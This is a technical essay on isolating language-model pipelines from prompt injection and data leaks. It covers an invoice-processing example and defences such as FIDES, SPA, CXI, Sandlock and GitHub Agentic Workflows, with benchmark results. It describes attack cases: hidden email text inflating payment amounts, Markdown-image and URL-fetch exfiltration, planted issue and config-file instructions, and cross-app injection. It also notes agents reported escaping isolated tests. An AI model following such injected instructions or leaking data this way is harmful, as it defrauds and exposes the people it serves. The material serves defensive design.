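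McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested how much encrypted traffic reveals about what a user asks a model. They sent 28 hosted models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with more than 11,000 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to recognise the money laundering questions from the traffic. They projected the results to 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 of the models, the classifier could find at least a fifth of the target conversations without a false alarm. The projection goes well beyond the size of their test set, so real accuracy could be lower.

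They also measured three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it resisted the defences more than other models did. The scores are the classifier's average precision, where 100% is perfect:

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% |

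Sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tested. Fake messages doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random text after McDonald and Bar Or reported the attack. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that major providers have already adopted both padding and token grouping.

Later attacks try to learn more than whether a conversation is about one topic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified which of six types of prompt a user had sent. Their accuracy was 76.7%, where guessing would give about 17%. They ran open models on their own server, so commercial services with padding might leak less. They also describe *NetEcho* (2025), an attack that reconstructs prompts and replies from traffic.

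An invoice worker always does the same task, so the type of prompt is not secret. The company can also turn streaming off, because no user is watching the reply appear. An observer then sees one response instead of a series of partial ones.

The length of that response still reveals a little. An amount of 4,200 euros is recorded as `420000`, while 48,000 euros is `4800000`, one character longer. Asking the model for a string of exactly seven digits, with leading zeros, would hide this difference. The size of the request also reveals roughly how long the email is, which the proxy can hide by padding requests to a few fixed sizes. For ordinary invoices, the company can probably add both leaks to its list of exceptions, though a clinic or a law firm might want the padding.

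### Making the system enforce the isolation

Most of the steps so far are settings that an engineer could undo by accident. Two recent systems make some of them harder to undo by having the operating system or the compiler enforce them.

Sandlock connects several programs in a pipeline and gives each its own permissions, which the kernel and a small supervising program enforce. In one example, the first program can read a private file and the second can't. If an attacker takes over the second program, it sees only what the first one sends through the pipe. The invoice company could divide its worker in the same way:

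| Program | Input | Network access | Holds the model key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parser | The raw email and attachments | None | No |
| Caller | Plain text from the parser | The proxy only | No |
| Validator | The model's reply | None | No |

The parser is the program most likely to have an exploitable bug, and it can't reach the proxy, which runs separately and is the only program with the key. Sandlock blocks any operation for which it can't reliably enforce a rule, and it won't start on a Linux kernel older than 6.12.

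Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Sandlock controls what each program can do but not what it writes to the pipe, so a compromised parser can still give the model a false invoice. They also note that Sandlock doesn't check whether the engineer divided the work sensibly, and that its memory limits are meant more for accidents than attacks. The company should therefore also set limits with cgroups, the Linux feature for capping what a group of processes can use. The published evidence that Sandlock blocks what it should is ten checks by its developers, all of which passed.

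*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* moves the check to compile time. In its version of Scala, the type `String -> Record` describes a function that turns text into a record and has no side effects. Suppose the company requires this type for its parsing code, and an engineer adds a line that writes rejected text to a log file. The function's type becomes `String ->{log} Record` because it now uses the log, and the program no longer compiles.

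The model call needs the network, so the framework provides a trusted library function that takes text, returns text, and gives the calling code no other abilities. The compiler can't check that the service behind the function retains nothing from each request, so the service's operator has to guarantee this.

In the paper's main security test, AI agents wrote code for a project that contained secrets, while planted instructions or the user's own request were meant to extract the secrets. Two models each went through 131 trials. Neither model leaked any secrets that had the protected type. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in eleven. The invoice company's own engineers write its code and aren't trying to get around the compiler, so the check should also catch most of their accidental side effects.

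The guarantee doesn't cover timing or any external program that the Scala code starts. The compiler can't check a PDF converter that runs as a separate program, for example, so the company would still need a sandbox for it.

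## Passing the output to software that can act

The payment system acts on the record the worker returns, however well the worker is isolated. If the hostile email has made the model write 48,000 euros instead of 4,200, the record still passes the validator, and that night the payment system sends the larger amount. Although the isolation worked, the company is short 43,800 euros until the supplier pays it back.

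The money goes to the supplier's account on file, so a dishonest supplier profits directly. An outsider who forged the email needs a second trick, such as writing to the supplier in the company's name and asking it to return the overpayment to a new account.

### Choosing the action and choosing its values

An attacker who controls the action can make the acting system do something its owner never intended, such as forwarding a file instead of paying a bill. If the attacker controls only the values, the system still pays the bill, but the attacker can change the amount, recipient or date.

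*SPA* gives an example that involves both. On Monday, a user asks an assistant to fetch an invoice and save its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a malicious instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice. If the model that plans the payment reads the stored invoice, the instruction can change the plan. If the model never reads it, the plan stays correct, but the payment may still go to the attacker's account, and this can happen even if the invoice contains no instruction.

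At the invoice company, ordinary code schedules a payment if is_invoice is true and files the email if not, so the attacker can influence the choice of action only through that one Boolean. Setting it to false makes a genuine invoice go unpaid. The attacker has much more influence over the other values, since the amount alone carries about 22 bits.

When the acting system is itself a language model that chooses which tools to call, any text it reads can affect its choice of action as well as the values used in that action. This makes the two harder to separate.

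### Effects triggered by displaying a record

Suppose an engineer adds a note field for the clerks who deal with failed invoices, and their review screen displays Markdown, a text format that supports links and images. Hidden text in an email makes the model write a note that embeds an image from the attacker's server. When a clerk opens the record, the browser fetches the image without a click, and the attacker learns when the record was opened and from which network. The image's address can also contain data, so if the supplier list were still in the prompt, the address could send the attacker another supplier's account number.

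The address can also point at the company's own systems, and the clerk's browser may then send the request with the clerk's login attached. Some payment systems are poorly designed and approve payments through a plain link. With such a system, displaying the record could approve a payment.

Neither request is a side effect of the ingestion step, because the step has already returned. The review screen is part of the system that acts, even though its designers probably think of it as read-only.

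Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, proposes treating a field as harmless data only if the software that receives it demonstrably does nothing with its contents. If the field can trigger a renderer, a webhook, a bot or another agent, its contents count as untrusted input again. Many everyday tools act on the contents of the fields they receive. Some spreadsheet programs treat a value that starts with an equals sign as a formula, and many chat applications fetch a link to build a preview.

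SPA checks everything it shows the user against a rule and replaces any item that breaks the rule with a redaction marker. For the clerks' notes, a rule that redacted all untrusted text would hide what the clerks need to read. Showing the note as plain text, as recommended earlier, avoids the problem, and the browser can also block images from other sites. The company should also make sure that no link can approve a payment by itself.

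### How FIDES decides what a planner may do

FIDES, the planner from Costa and colleagues, lets a language model choose tools without reading most untrusted content. It labels each piece of data with who may read it and whether an outsider could have influenced it. A result computed from several inputs is trusted only if every input is trusted.

These labels quickly become useless in an ordinary agent, because once the planner has read one email from a stranger, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted, including its next tool call. FIDES avoids this by hiding data in variables, as Willison's design does, but it hides only data that would change the label of the conversation. For example, the planner can still read an authenticated sender address while the body of the same email stays hidden.

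Suppose a manager asks an assistant to summarise the latest email from a supplier and send the summary to Maria in accounts. As in Willison's example, the planner receives only the names of the variables that hold the email's text and the summary. To get the summary, it calls `query_llm`, a tool that passes the text and a question to an isolated model. The summary inherits the labels of the email's text, so it is untrusted. When the planner outputs a request to send the summary to Maria, FIDES checks the request against its policies before it replaces the variable name with the summary and sends the message.

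The planner can also read a variable with a tool called `inspect`, but the conversation then takes on the variable's labels. As discussed earlier, a policy may accept an answer limited to a Boolean or a short list despite its origin.

Costa and colleagues give two example policies:

- **Consequential actions.** A tool call with consequences may go ahead only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted.
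- **Confidentiality.** A tool call may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data.

The confidentiality policy alone doesn't stop injection. An attacker could still make the agent send a misleading message, as long as the recipients were allowed to read its contents. When both policies are in force, a call that sends data out has to pass both checks.

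The policy on consequential actions would block the message to Maria because the summary is untrusted. Costa and colleagues therefore suggest that a policy can require the call and the recipient to be trusted while allowing untrusted text in the message. An attacker could then make the summary false or empty, but couldn't change who receives it.

A payment has no such harmless argument. If the invoice company used FIDES with the strict policy, FIDES would block every payment whose amount came from an email. A policy that checked only the decision to pay would allow the 48,000 euro payment.

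### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. In the attacked runs, the tools return data containing instructions written by an attacker who knows which tools the agent has. They compared FIDES with a basic planner, which reads every tool result directly.

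With GPT-4o and policy checks off, injection succeeded 152 times against the basic planner and 21 times against FIDES. The 21 attacks on FIDES succeeded because the planner could still inspect an untrusted variable and continue. With the checks on, Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks against either planner.

The checks had very different effects on the number of tasks each planner completed when there was no attack:

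| Setting | Basic planner, checks off → on | FIDES, checks off → on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace | 75.0% → 37.0% | 63.5% → 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% → 73.0% | 50.0% → 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% → 37.5% | 65.0% → 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% → 20.0% | 63.8% → 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the checks halved the basic planner's completion rate, from 84% to 42%, and lowered FIDES's from 61% to 50%. The basic planner still completed more travel tasks than FIDES because many of those tasks use tools that the policies allow even after the agent has read untrusted text.

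A stronger model made hiding data much less costly. The next table shows how far FIDES was ahead of the basic planner or behind it, on average:

| Model | Checks off | Checks on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 23.7 points behind | 8 points ahead |
| o1 | 6.3 points behind | 16 points ahead |

GPT-4o often mixed up variable names or failed to use `query_llm` when it should have. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, used variables and `query_llm` better, which raised FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68% with the checks on. Both models are old, so the checks would probably lower completion rates even less with current ones.

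Some tasks would fail even with a perfect model. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, and the policies block the resulting payment because the file is untrusted. The invoice company is in the same situation.

The result of zero successful attacks also excludes three that AgentDojo's scoring counted against FIDES with the checks on. Costa and colleagues removed these after reading the runs. Across the planners, they removed cases where the policy had blocked the attacker's call, cases where the policy allowed the action, and attacks that changed a text without changing the planner's actions or leaking anything. They also say the policies in these tests did not check tool arguments, so an attack that changed only the amount of a payment could have passed. The tests are good evidence that FIDES protects the choice of action, but little evidence about whether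 it prevents corrupted values.

The labels were also unusually well chosen, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company has to decide which fields are untrusted without knowing which ones future attacks will use.

### Fixing the whole plan before any tool runs

FIDES lets its planner continue after each tool result, but SPA calls the planner only once per request, before any tool has run. The planner must therefore write the complete plan in advance. It uses a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query an isolated model, display something, choose between two branches, and repeat steps for each item in a list. The language has no arithmetic or text templates, so ordinary code can determine exactly which values each step depends on.

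A plan for paying an invoice might look like this:

1. Call the email tool and name the result `email`.
2. Ask the isolated model to extract a record from `email`, and name it `record`.
3. If `record.is_invoice` is true, call the payment tool with `record.amount`.

Before running anything, SPA labels each value in the plan. The email is untrusted, so the record is too, because reading untrusted text with an isolated model never makes it more trustworthy. If the payment tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects the plan. It would do so even if the amount were a constant from the user's request, because whether the payment happens depends on an untrusted Boolean. FIDES's formal guarantee does not cover this kind of influence.

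When SPA rejects a plan, the request fails. SPA doesn't send the planner the reason or prompt it for another plan. If it did, the planner could keep changing an unsafe plan until one version got through.

After a successful run, SPA stores the results with their labels. On Tuesday, the planner in the Acme example receives a description of the stored invoice, including its fields and the request that produced it, but none of its contents. If the new plan retrieves the invoice, the invoice keeps its label, so an untrusted account number is still untrusted a day later.

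The invoice company could easily lose track of where an amount came from. Once its code saves a record to the invoice table, an amount that a model read from an email looks the same as one that a clerk typed in. A column recording the source of each amount would let the payment system tell them apart.

*SPA* reports tests on AgentDojo and on a version called AgentDojo-MQ, which splits each task into several requests so that results have to survive between them. The planner and the isolated model both used GPT-5.4 nano. The completion rates are for runs without attacks:

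| Benchmark | Label checks | Tasks completed | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The completion rate falls because the checks reject legitimate plans. On AgentDojo, the checks reduced the share of runs that got as far as executing a plan from about 81% to 37%. They stopped about 53% of runs, typically because a plan passed the output of an untrusted tool to a tool that required more trustworthy input. Many ordinary tasks require this, such as paying a bill that arrived by email.

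The remaining 0.2% may not represent attacks that actually succeeded. AgentDojo counted two travel runs as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plans, and those two runs would account for roughly all of it.

Most of the protection in these tests came from fixing the plan early, since only four of 949 attacks succeeded on AgentDojo without label checks. Adding the checks stopped those four but lowered the task completion rate by 24 percentage points. The benchmark may understate the value of the checks because it mainly tests planted instructions, which a fixed plan is already good at stopping. All four successful attacks came from a single banking task, which Costa and colleagues describe as requiring the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. A company whose main business is paying amounts that strangers send it would face that kind of attack much more often than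 it occurs in the benchmark.

According to *SPA*, CaMeL instead records where each value came from and who may receive it, and enforces separately written policies for each tool, so its guarantees depend on those policies being correct and complete.

### Releasing one value for one use

A payment system must accept some untrusted amounts to pay invoices automatically, but if it accepts them all, an attacker can set the amount. Endorsement addresses this by having trusted code compare the proposed value with records the attacker can't change before releasing it for a particular use. *SPA* lists something similar as future work, a limited release after an explicit check.

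Santos-Grueiro describes a detailed version, a system called CXI that checks each action immediately before it happens. A model may propose a value, such as the path of a file it found in an error log. The value stays untrusted until ordinary code puts it into a standard form and checks it against trusted data. The code then issues a release that names one destination field. A release for the file path can't also be used to choose the tool, and the word "approved" in a log can't fill the field that records whether a manager approved the change.

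The release covers only the value. CXI requires separate permission to run the action, and each permission works only once. CXI ties the permission and the released values to a digest of the exact action, which is a short code computed from the action's contents. If anything changes after the check, the digest no longer matches and CXI refuses to run the action. Together, these rules stop an attacker from getting approval for one payment and then substituting another, or from triggering the same payment twice.

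A schema can't do this job because it checks only the form of a value, not whether the value's source was allowed to choose it. In all 192 test cases where a model's output only had to match a schema, untrusted text determined protected fields. CXI blocked all of these while still allowing the legitimate actions.

In a larger test with 400 coding tasks, CXI allowed no unauthorised actions, and agents completed 231 tasks safely. In 73 of the others, the system couldn't parse the model's output, and in 61 it never authorised the proposed change. Santos-Grueiro designed both CXI and these tests, and he doesn't claim that the checking code is complete. If that code accepts a bad value, CXI will carry out the bad action. An audit of the rules for 24 kinds of action found 18 problems, nine of them severe. The problems included approvals written in ordinary prose and releases that didn't name a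 destination.

### Matching an invoice to a purchase order

The invoice company already has suitable independent records. When it orders goods, its purchasing department creates a purchase order that lists the supplier, currency and agreed price. When the goods arrive, the warehouse records the delivery. A supplier can't change either record by sending an email.

Suppose the company ordered goods for 4,200 euros from supplier 117, and the warehouse has confirmed delivery. The endorsement code handles an incoming record as follows:

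1. It identifies the supplier from the authenticated sender address, without using anything the model wrote.
2. It finds that supplier's orders that the warehouse has marked as delivered and that nobody has invoiced yet.
3. It looks for an order with the same currency and exactly the proposed amount. If there isn't exactly one, the email goes to a clerk.
4. It creates a payment for that order, copying the amount from the order and the account from the supplier file.
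5. In the same database transaction, it marks the order as invoiced.

| Amount in the record | Company's own records | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,200 euros | One delivered order for 4,200 euros | The code releases the payment |
| 48,000 euros | One delivered order for 4,200 euros | A clerk checks the email |
| 4,200 euros, a day later | The order is already marked as invoiced | A clerk checks the email |
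| 4,200 euros | The goods haven't arrived | A clerk checks the email |

The fifth step makes the release work only once. Without it, an attacker could send the same invoice twenty times and get it paid twenty times. It belongs in the same transaction because two workers might otherwise match the same order at the same moment. The company should also send the bank a fixed reference for each order and have the bank reject repeats. Santos-Grueiro similarly notes that CXI can refuse a duplicate request but can't guarantee what an outside system does with the one it sends.

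The model's amount now only helps to select an order. If supplier 117 has three orders waiting for an invoice, all for different amounts, an attacker who controls the model can choose among four outcomes: getting one of the three paid, or none. That choice carries 2 bits, compared with 22 bits for the original amount field. The company also already owed each possible payment for goods it has received. An attacker gains about as much as from sending an ordinary false invoice, which is the standard set at the start for an ingestion step.

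Companies often accept small differences, for example to cover shipping. With a tolerance of 2%, an attacker could add up to 84 euros to this invoice, so the company should also cap the total difference it accepts from each supplier per month.

The check only works if the record is independent of the email. A second model that reads the same email to confirm the amount isn't an independent check, since the hidden text can influence both models. A purchase order that suppliers can edit through an online portal isn't independent either.

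Some invoices, such as those for electricity or legal advice, have no purchase order. For these, code can at least check that the amount appears in the text a human reader would see. This catches the hidden demand for 48,000 euros, but an attacker can get around it by mentioning 48,000 in a harmless part of the visible text, such as an advertisement. A clerk should therefore check each payment before approving it, or the company can set a fixed range for each regular bill. If a fifth of the 10,000 daily emails had no purchase order, clerks would have to check 2,000 a day, so setting ranges would probably be worthwhile.

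Endorsement doesn't help when an injection causes the model to omit a real invoice, because there is no proposed payment to check. Code can partly address this by using the same records to list, once a day, deliveries more than 30 days old that still have no invoice. A clerk can then ask those suppliers what happened.

### When a model decides what to endorse

In the purchase order example, people write the endorsement code before any email arrives. Every kind of document needs its own check, so a developer might let a model make these decisions instead. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows how this affects a system's guarantees.

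LLMbda is a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label and endorsement is an explicit command. Its designers proved in the proof assistant Lean that a program without endorsement satisfies a form of noninterference, meaning that untrusted input can affect whether the program finishes but can't otherwise influence any result labelled as trusted. This holds whatever the model writes, even if it writes the program itself.

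Endorsement weakens the trust guarantee, because once a plan endorses an untrusted value, that value passes every later check as though it were trusted. Endorsement doesn't weaken the secrecy guarantee, because it changes only the trust part of a label. A value that depends on private data stays private after endorsement, and the system can still stop it from reaching an outsider. For the invoice company, the secrecy guarantee would prevent an endorsed amount from leaking another supplier's details, but it wouldn't prevent the company from paying the wrong amount.

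Garby and colleagues also built an agent in LLMbda whose model can include endorsements in its plans. The model practises on an artificial copy of the environment, and the agent runs the plan on real data only once it is finished. An attacker's text therefore can't affect which values the plan endorses, though the model may still endorse too much.

A test of the agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks covered three models and 1,296 attacked runs. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairings, a plan for the user's task would never include the tool calls the attack needed, so separating planning from reading was generally enough to stop the attack. Two attacks succeeded across all the runs, both with GPT-5.2 and in the same scenario. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. Under the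 plan, the file's contents counted as trusted, so the agent made the attacker's payment.

Garby and colleagues think information-flow control can't stop this attack, because only the meaning of the text distinguishes the false request from a real one. Blocking it would require refusing to endorse anything from the file. When they removed the endorsement command, two of the models completed fewer tasks in runs without an attack. Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75% to 62.5%, and MiMo-v2.5 from 64.6% to 54.2%. The size of the drop is very uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks, but a drop makes sense, since an agent can't pay a bill from a file if it may not use the file's contents.

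The successful attacks resemble what could happen to a company that endorses every invoice amount that passes its validator. Checking against a purchase order would probably have stopped them, because the false payment request would not have matched anything the company owed. The benchmark's user had no such record, and a label could not have supplied one.

The company's engineers can also make endorsement hard to skip by accident. The payment function could accept only values of a type, such as `ApprovedPayment`, that only the purchase-order matching code and the clerks' approval screen can create. An engineer who passes the model's amount straight to the payment function would then get a compiler error, and a reviewer checking how untrusted amounts become payments would only have to read those two pieces of code.

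## When reading the content requires tools

The purchase-order check needs an amount, and some emails don't contain one. One supplier sends a link to an invoice on its website. Another attaches a spreadsheet in an old format that the company's converter can't open, and a third writes "same as last month, plus 200 euros". A clerk would click the link, find a program that opens the file, or look up last month's invoice. To let the model do the same, designers give it tools that fetch web pages, run code on a file, or query a database.

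These tools only read, but they can still break a contract under which the step changes nothing, because most reads send a request somewhere and whoever receives the request learns something from it.

### Reads that act as effects

Suppose the ingestion model can fetch any web address, and an engineer has put the supplier list back in its prompt. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to fetch a page from the attacker's server, adding another supplier's account number to the end of the address. The server returns an empty page and logs the number. This attack takes one email, whereas stealing an account number through the failure value took about 60.

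A model that can only choose one of eight links in the attacker's email can still reveal 3 bits.

With a database lookup, no outsider sees the request, but the reply brings private data into the model's context. A model following injected instructions can then copy that data into the record or into the next address it fetches. The lookup also breaks the contract's rule that the output depend only on the email and the fixed instructions.

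| Tool | Who receives the request | What an injected model can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code that runs on the attachment, with no network or secrets | Nobody outside the step | Falsify the record |
| Database lookup | The database and anyone who reads its logs | Bring private data into the context |
| Web search | The search company | Send it any text that fits in a query |
| Web fetch | The owner of the address | Send them any text that fits in an address |

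Running code can be the safest of the four tools. If the code runs in a sandbox that holds only the attachment and is deleted afterwards, the result goes only to the model.

The worst combination is a lookup of private data followed by an outside fetch, because a model with private data in its context shouldn't choose requests that outsiders can see. If a task needs both tools, the system should do the outside fetches first and cut off outside access before the first lookup.

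Fetched pages can also change. The attacker's server can show one invoice to the company's software and a different one to a clerk who opens the link an hour later, so the company should save the page the model read and show the clerk that copy.

### Three ways to arrange the reading

The company could have ordinary code open every attachment and follow every link before the model starts. The model then reads the results without tools and can't influence the requests, so the sender learns only that the company fetched the page, and when. However, opening a link can trigger an action, as with link previews. An attacker could also fill emails with links to someone else's website to make the company's software flood it with requests.

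Trusted code could instead fetch only from an allowlist. The company's supplier file might record the web domain where each supplier publishes invoices, and the code would follow a link only if it points to that domain. The code should also refuse redirects to other domains and any address inside the company's network. Links from new suppliers would go to a clerk.

In the third arrangement, the model requests a page and a separate process decides whether to fetch it. Ordinary code can number the links in the email and have the model return a number. With five links and a "none" option, that choice carries at most 2.6 bits of information. The code then fetches the page and starts a fresh model call to read it. If the model instead writes the address itself, the separate process has to determine whether the address hides data, which is about as hard as recognising an injection.

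| Arrangement | What the model's choice of reads can reveal | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch everything first | Nothing | Unneeded and sometimes harmful requests |
| Code fetches from an allowlist | Nothing | Unlisted sites need a clerk |
| Model picks a numbered link | 2.6 bits per round with five links | More code and more model calls |
| Model writes an address for approval | Whatever fits in an approved address | The check is unreliable |

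The allowlist is probably the best choice for invoices. Ordinary code can often do database lookups after the model has finished. If an invoice reads "same as last month, plus 200 euros", the model could return 200 euros and one of three labels, "total", "increase" or "decrease". The label adds 1.6 bits to the record. The code then finds last month's invoice and calculates the new total, so the old amount never enters a prompt.

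This works because the company knows in advance what an invoice might refer to. Someone investigating a bug report doesn't know which files will matter until they have read a few, so an agent doing this job needs to choose which files to read.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub hosts software projects and runs automated jobs for them through GitHub Actions. A job can start when someone opens an issue to report a bug or opens a pull request to propose a code change. GitHub (2026) released Agentic Workflows as a public preview on 11 June. It lets a developer describe a task in ordinary language and have a coding agent carry it out. Typical tasks include sorting new issues, finding out why a test failed and updating documentation.

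On a public project, a stranger can write the issue that the agent reads. According to *GitInject* (2026), a study of such attacks, agents in these pipelines commonly have a token with access to the repository, can post comments that all contributors see, and can run shell commands. Some can also trigger further jobs.

GitHub's *Under the hood*, a post from March 2026, describes a design that gives the agent much less access. GitHub assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and to misuse whatever channels it has. The agent can read the repository but can't change it. It writes its proposed changes to a file, and a separate job carries them out after the agent has stopped.

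Suppose a stranger opens an issue that describes a plausible bug and also tells the agent to post the project's secrets and close all other issues. Before the agent sees the issue, software turns HTML tags and hidden comments into visible text, strips control characters and removes links to unapproved domains. These steps don't remove instructions written in plain English.

A second filter selects text by its author. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, agents in public repositories can by default read only content from owners, members and collaborators. This would keep the stranger's issue out, but a workflow that sorts bug reports from the public has to lower the setting or wait for a trusted reviewer to approve each report.

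### The firewall, the tool gateway and the model proxy

The agent runs in a container, and three trusted components control its connections to everything else.

The firewall sends the agent's web traffic through a proxy with a list of permitted domains, and logs each request. This includes web fetches and searches that run in the container, but would not include a search that the model's provider runs on its own servers. The list limits who receives a request but not what the request contains. Developers can add whole groups of domains, such as those of the Python and npm package registries. Anyone can publish a package there, so an attacker's text can reach the agent from a permitted domain.

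The tool gateway starts each set of tools in its own container and holds their credentials. It gives the agent only the tools on an allowlist. For example, the agent could be allowed to search code and read issues but not delete a repository.

The model proxy holds the key for the language model. GitHub warns that the proxy doesn't check which program in the agent's container is calling it, so any code running there can use the model. The invoice company's proxy is stricter because it writes the whole request except the email, but an agent has to write its own requests because each one depends on what it has just read.

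If the agent follows instructions in the untrusted content to search its container for secrets, it should find neither the model key nor the tool credentials. GitHub also makes most of the machine's files read-only and hides selected folders by placing empty ones over them.

### From a proposed change to a real one

To post a comment, the agent calls a tool that works over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The tool checks the arguments, adds a line to a file, and reports success, although nothing has happened on GitHub yet. The line looks like this:

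```json
{"type": "add_comment", "body": "I can reproduce this bug on Linux."}
```

When the agent stops, its job uploads the file. A second model then looks for leaked secrets and malicious code in the proposed changes. It has no write access and returns only pass or fail, so it is close to an ingestion model. The attacker's text may fool it, but the proposed changes must still pass the checks in ordinary code.

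GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated 1 October, puts those checks and the final write in a fixed order:

| Stage | What the processor does | What happens on failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Checks each operation against its schema | Rejects the operation |
| 2 | Counts the operations of each type | Rejects all operations of that type |
| 3 | Removes dangerous content from text | Rejects text it can't make safe |
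| 4 | Checks links, if the developer has listed permitted domains | Removes the link |
| 5 | Checks any request to change another repository | Rejects the operation |
| 6 | Resolves references to items the agent wants to create | Rejects the operation |
| 7 | Makes the change on GitHub | Reports an error |

According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, an agent may by default create one issue, post one comment and add three labels per run. If it requests two comments, neither is posted. A prompt injection can therefore block a genuine comment by making the agent request a second one, just as hidden text can make an invoice fail.

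The developer also chooses which operations are available to the agent. If the workflow permits only comments and labels, the stranger's instruction to close other issues has no effect because the agent has no tool for closing issues. The agent can comment only on the issue that started the run, unless the developer has allowed it to choose a different one. This restriction resembles the FIDES policy of accepting untrusted text when the recipient is trusted.

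The job that makes the changes gets only the permissions it needs. A job that creates issues, for example, can't change code.

GitHub's rules differ from the invoice company's in two ways. The tool returns the reason for each rejected call so that the agent can correct it, whereas *SPA* withholds the reason so that its planner can't keep trying. The processor also skips any corrupt line in the file and carries out the rest. That is reasonable for separate comments and labels, but an invoice validator should reject the whole reply, because the fields of a payment depend on each other.

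### What the specification requires and what risks remain

Above all, the agent must never have a credential that can write to GitHub. It must pass its proposed changes through the file storage built into GitHub Actions, not through shared folders, environment variables or a network connection. No invalid operation may reach GitHub's API.

A product can leave out optional operations and still conform partially, but it must implement the complete security architecture. A script reads the finished configuration and checks that the agent's job has no write permissions. Other tests submit too many operations or name a forbidden repository. Regression tests check that the agent can't choose a target unless the developer has allowed it.

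Some of the checks are weaker. One automated check confirms only that the code calls a text-cleaning function, so separate tests have to feed that function malicious text to see whether it works. The specification relies on a manual security review to check that the agent can't obtain the write job's credentials.

GitHub lists eight threats and says what could still go wrong with each:

| Threat | Remaining risk |
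| --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | The agent posts plausible but inappropriate text within its limits |
| Changed configuration | Someone who controls the source repository can change any workflow |
| Leaked credentials | The scan misses a secret in a new or disguised format |
| Excessive use | The agent uses everything its limits allow |
| Access to other repositories | A badly written allowlist permits the wrong one |
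| Poisoned cache | A compromised machine edits the cache's history directly |
| Fake copy of a repository | The agent redirects a permitted change to a different folder |
| Private data in public places | A developer turns the protection off |

The limits apply to each run separately. An attacker who opens 100 issues may start 100 runs, and each run can post its own comment. GitHub also puts side channels and covert channels out of scope, so the design isn't guaranteed to prevent an agent from leaking data through channels such as the timing of its requests to permitted websites.

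### How this differs from a model with no tools

GitHub's agent doesn't change the repository itself, so it satisfies the part of the contract that requires the repository to be the same before and after the call, but not the rest.

Its requests reach other people's servers while it works. Its output depends on everything it has read, which may include private code and other people's issues. That output can be a comment of up to 65,536 characters, which is about 430,000 bits even in plain ASCII. By comparison, the invoice company's 10,000 daily records carry about 250,000 bits in total.

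In *GitLost*, Levi reports an attack that used this combination. An outsider who posted an issue in an organisation's public repository could make an agentic workflow reveal data from the organisation's private repositories. Levi's employer, Noma Security, sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in such findings, but the attack follows the pattern that Dongol analysed, in which a model without tools quotes private notes in its reply. Separating the agent from the write job doesn't prevent this, because the write job is supposed to post comments. GitHub added this threat to its list on 29 September 2026, and the specification now requires workflows that handle private data to restrict public destinations by default.

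In July and August 2026, OpenAI, the evaluation organisation METR and Anthropic published accounts of agents that had reached real organisations' systems from supposedly isolated tests. These agents had tools, so the incidents are evidence about how hard it is to contain an agent that can act, rather than about an ingestion model that can only return a record.

Blocked connection attempts are also harder to interpret when a model has tools. A coding agent may hit the firewall several times a day while installing packages. An invoice worker only needs to contact its proxy, so even one blocked attempt is suspicious.

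### Tools that share one trust domain

By default, all steps of a GitHub Actions job share one trust domain, so any step can interfere with the others. GitHub notes that this is useful for ordinary scripts, which do the same thing every time and often need each other's files. But when a step runs an agent, one prompt injection can reach every secret on the machine.

Putting each tool in its own container only partly solves this, because all the tools' replies go into the same model context. *Confused ChatGPT* demonstrates attacks that exploit this kind of sharing on six ChatGPT models. Third-party apps in ChatGPT run in separate sandboxed frames but share one conversation with the user. A malicious app can add a message to that conversation saying that hotel searches for Tokyo should use Osaka instead. When the user later opens an honest hotel app, the model sends it the wrong city. The attack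 needs no access to the hotel app.

Files can connect components in the same way. *GitInject* describes a pull request in which an attacker adds a configuration file for the coding agent. If the workflow copies the proposed changes into the agent's folder, the agent may load that file as instructions with higher priority than ordinary content.

GitHub found a related problem in its own design. The agent can write to the project folder, where a process with a GitHub token later works. An injected agent could therefore create a fake copy of another repository and try to make the process use it. Under rules from late September, the process must first check a list that trusted software wrote before the run. While searching, it must not run any programs that a copy supplies.

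### Messages in natural language

A comment sent from one component to another can carry instructions. Some operations that GitHub permits can start another workflow or assign an issue to another agent. A stranger's issue could make one agent write a comment whose instructions a second agent follows, even if the second agent never reads issues from strangers.

Cleaning the text helps only a little. The processor can remove scripts and links, but it can't alter code blocks without breaking the code. An attacker can put instructions in a code block, and a model will read them like any other text.

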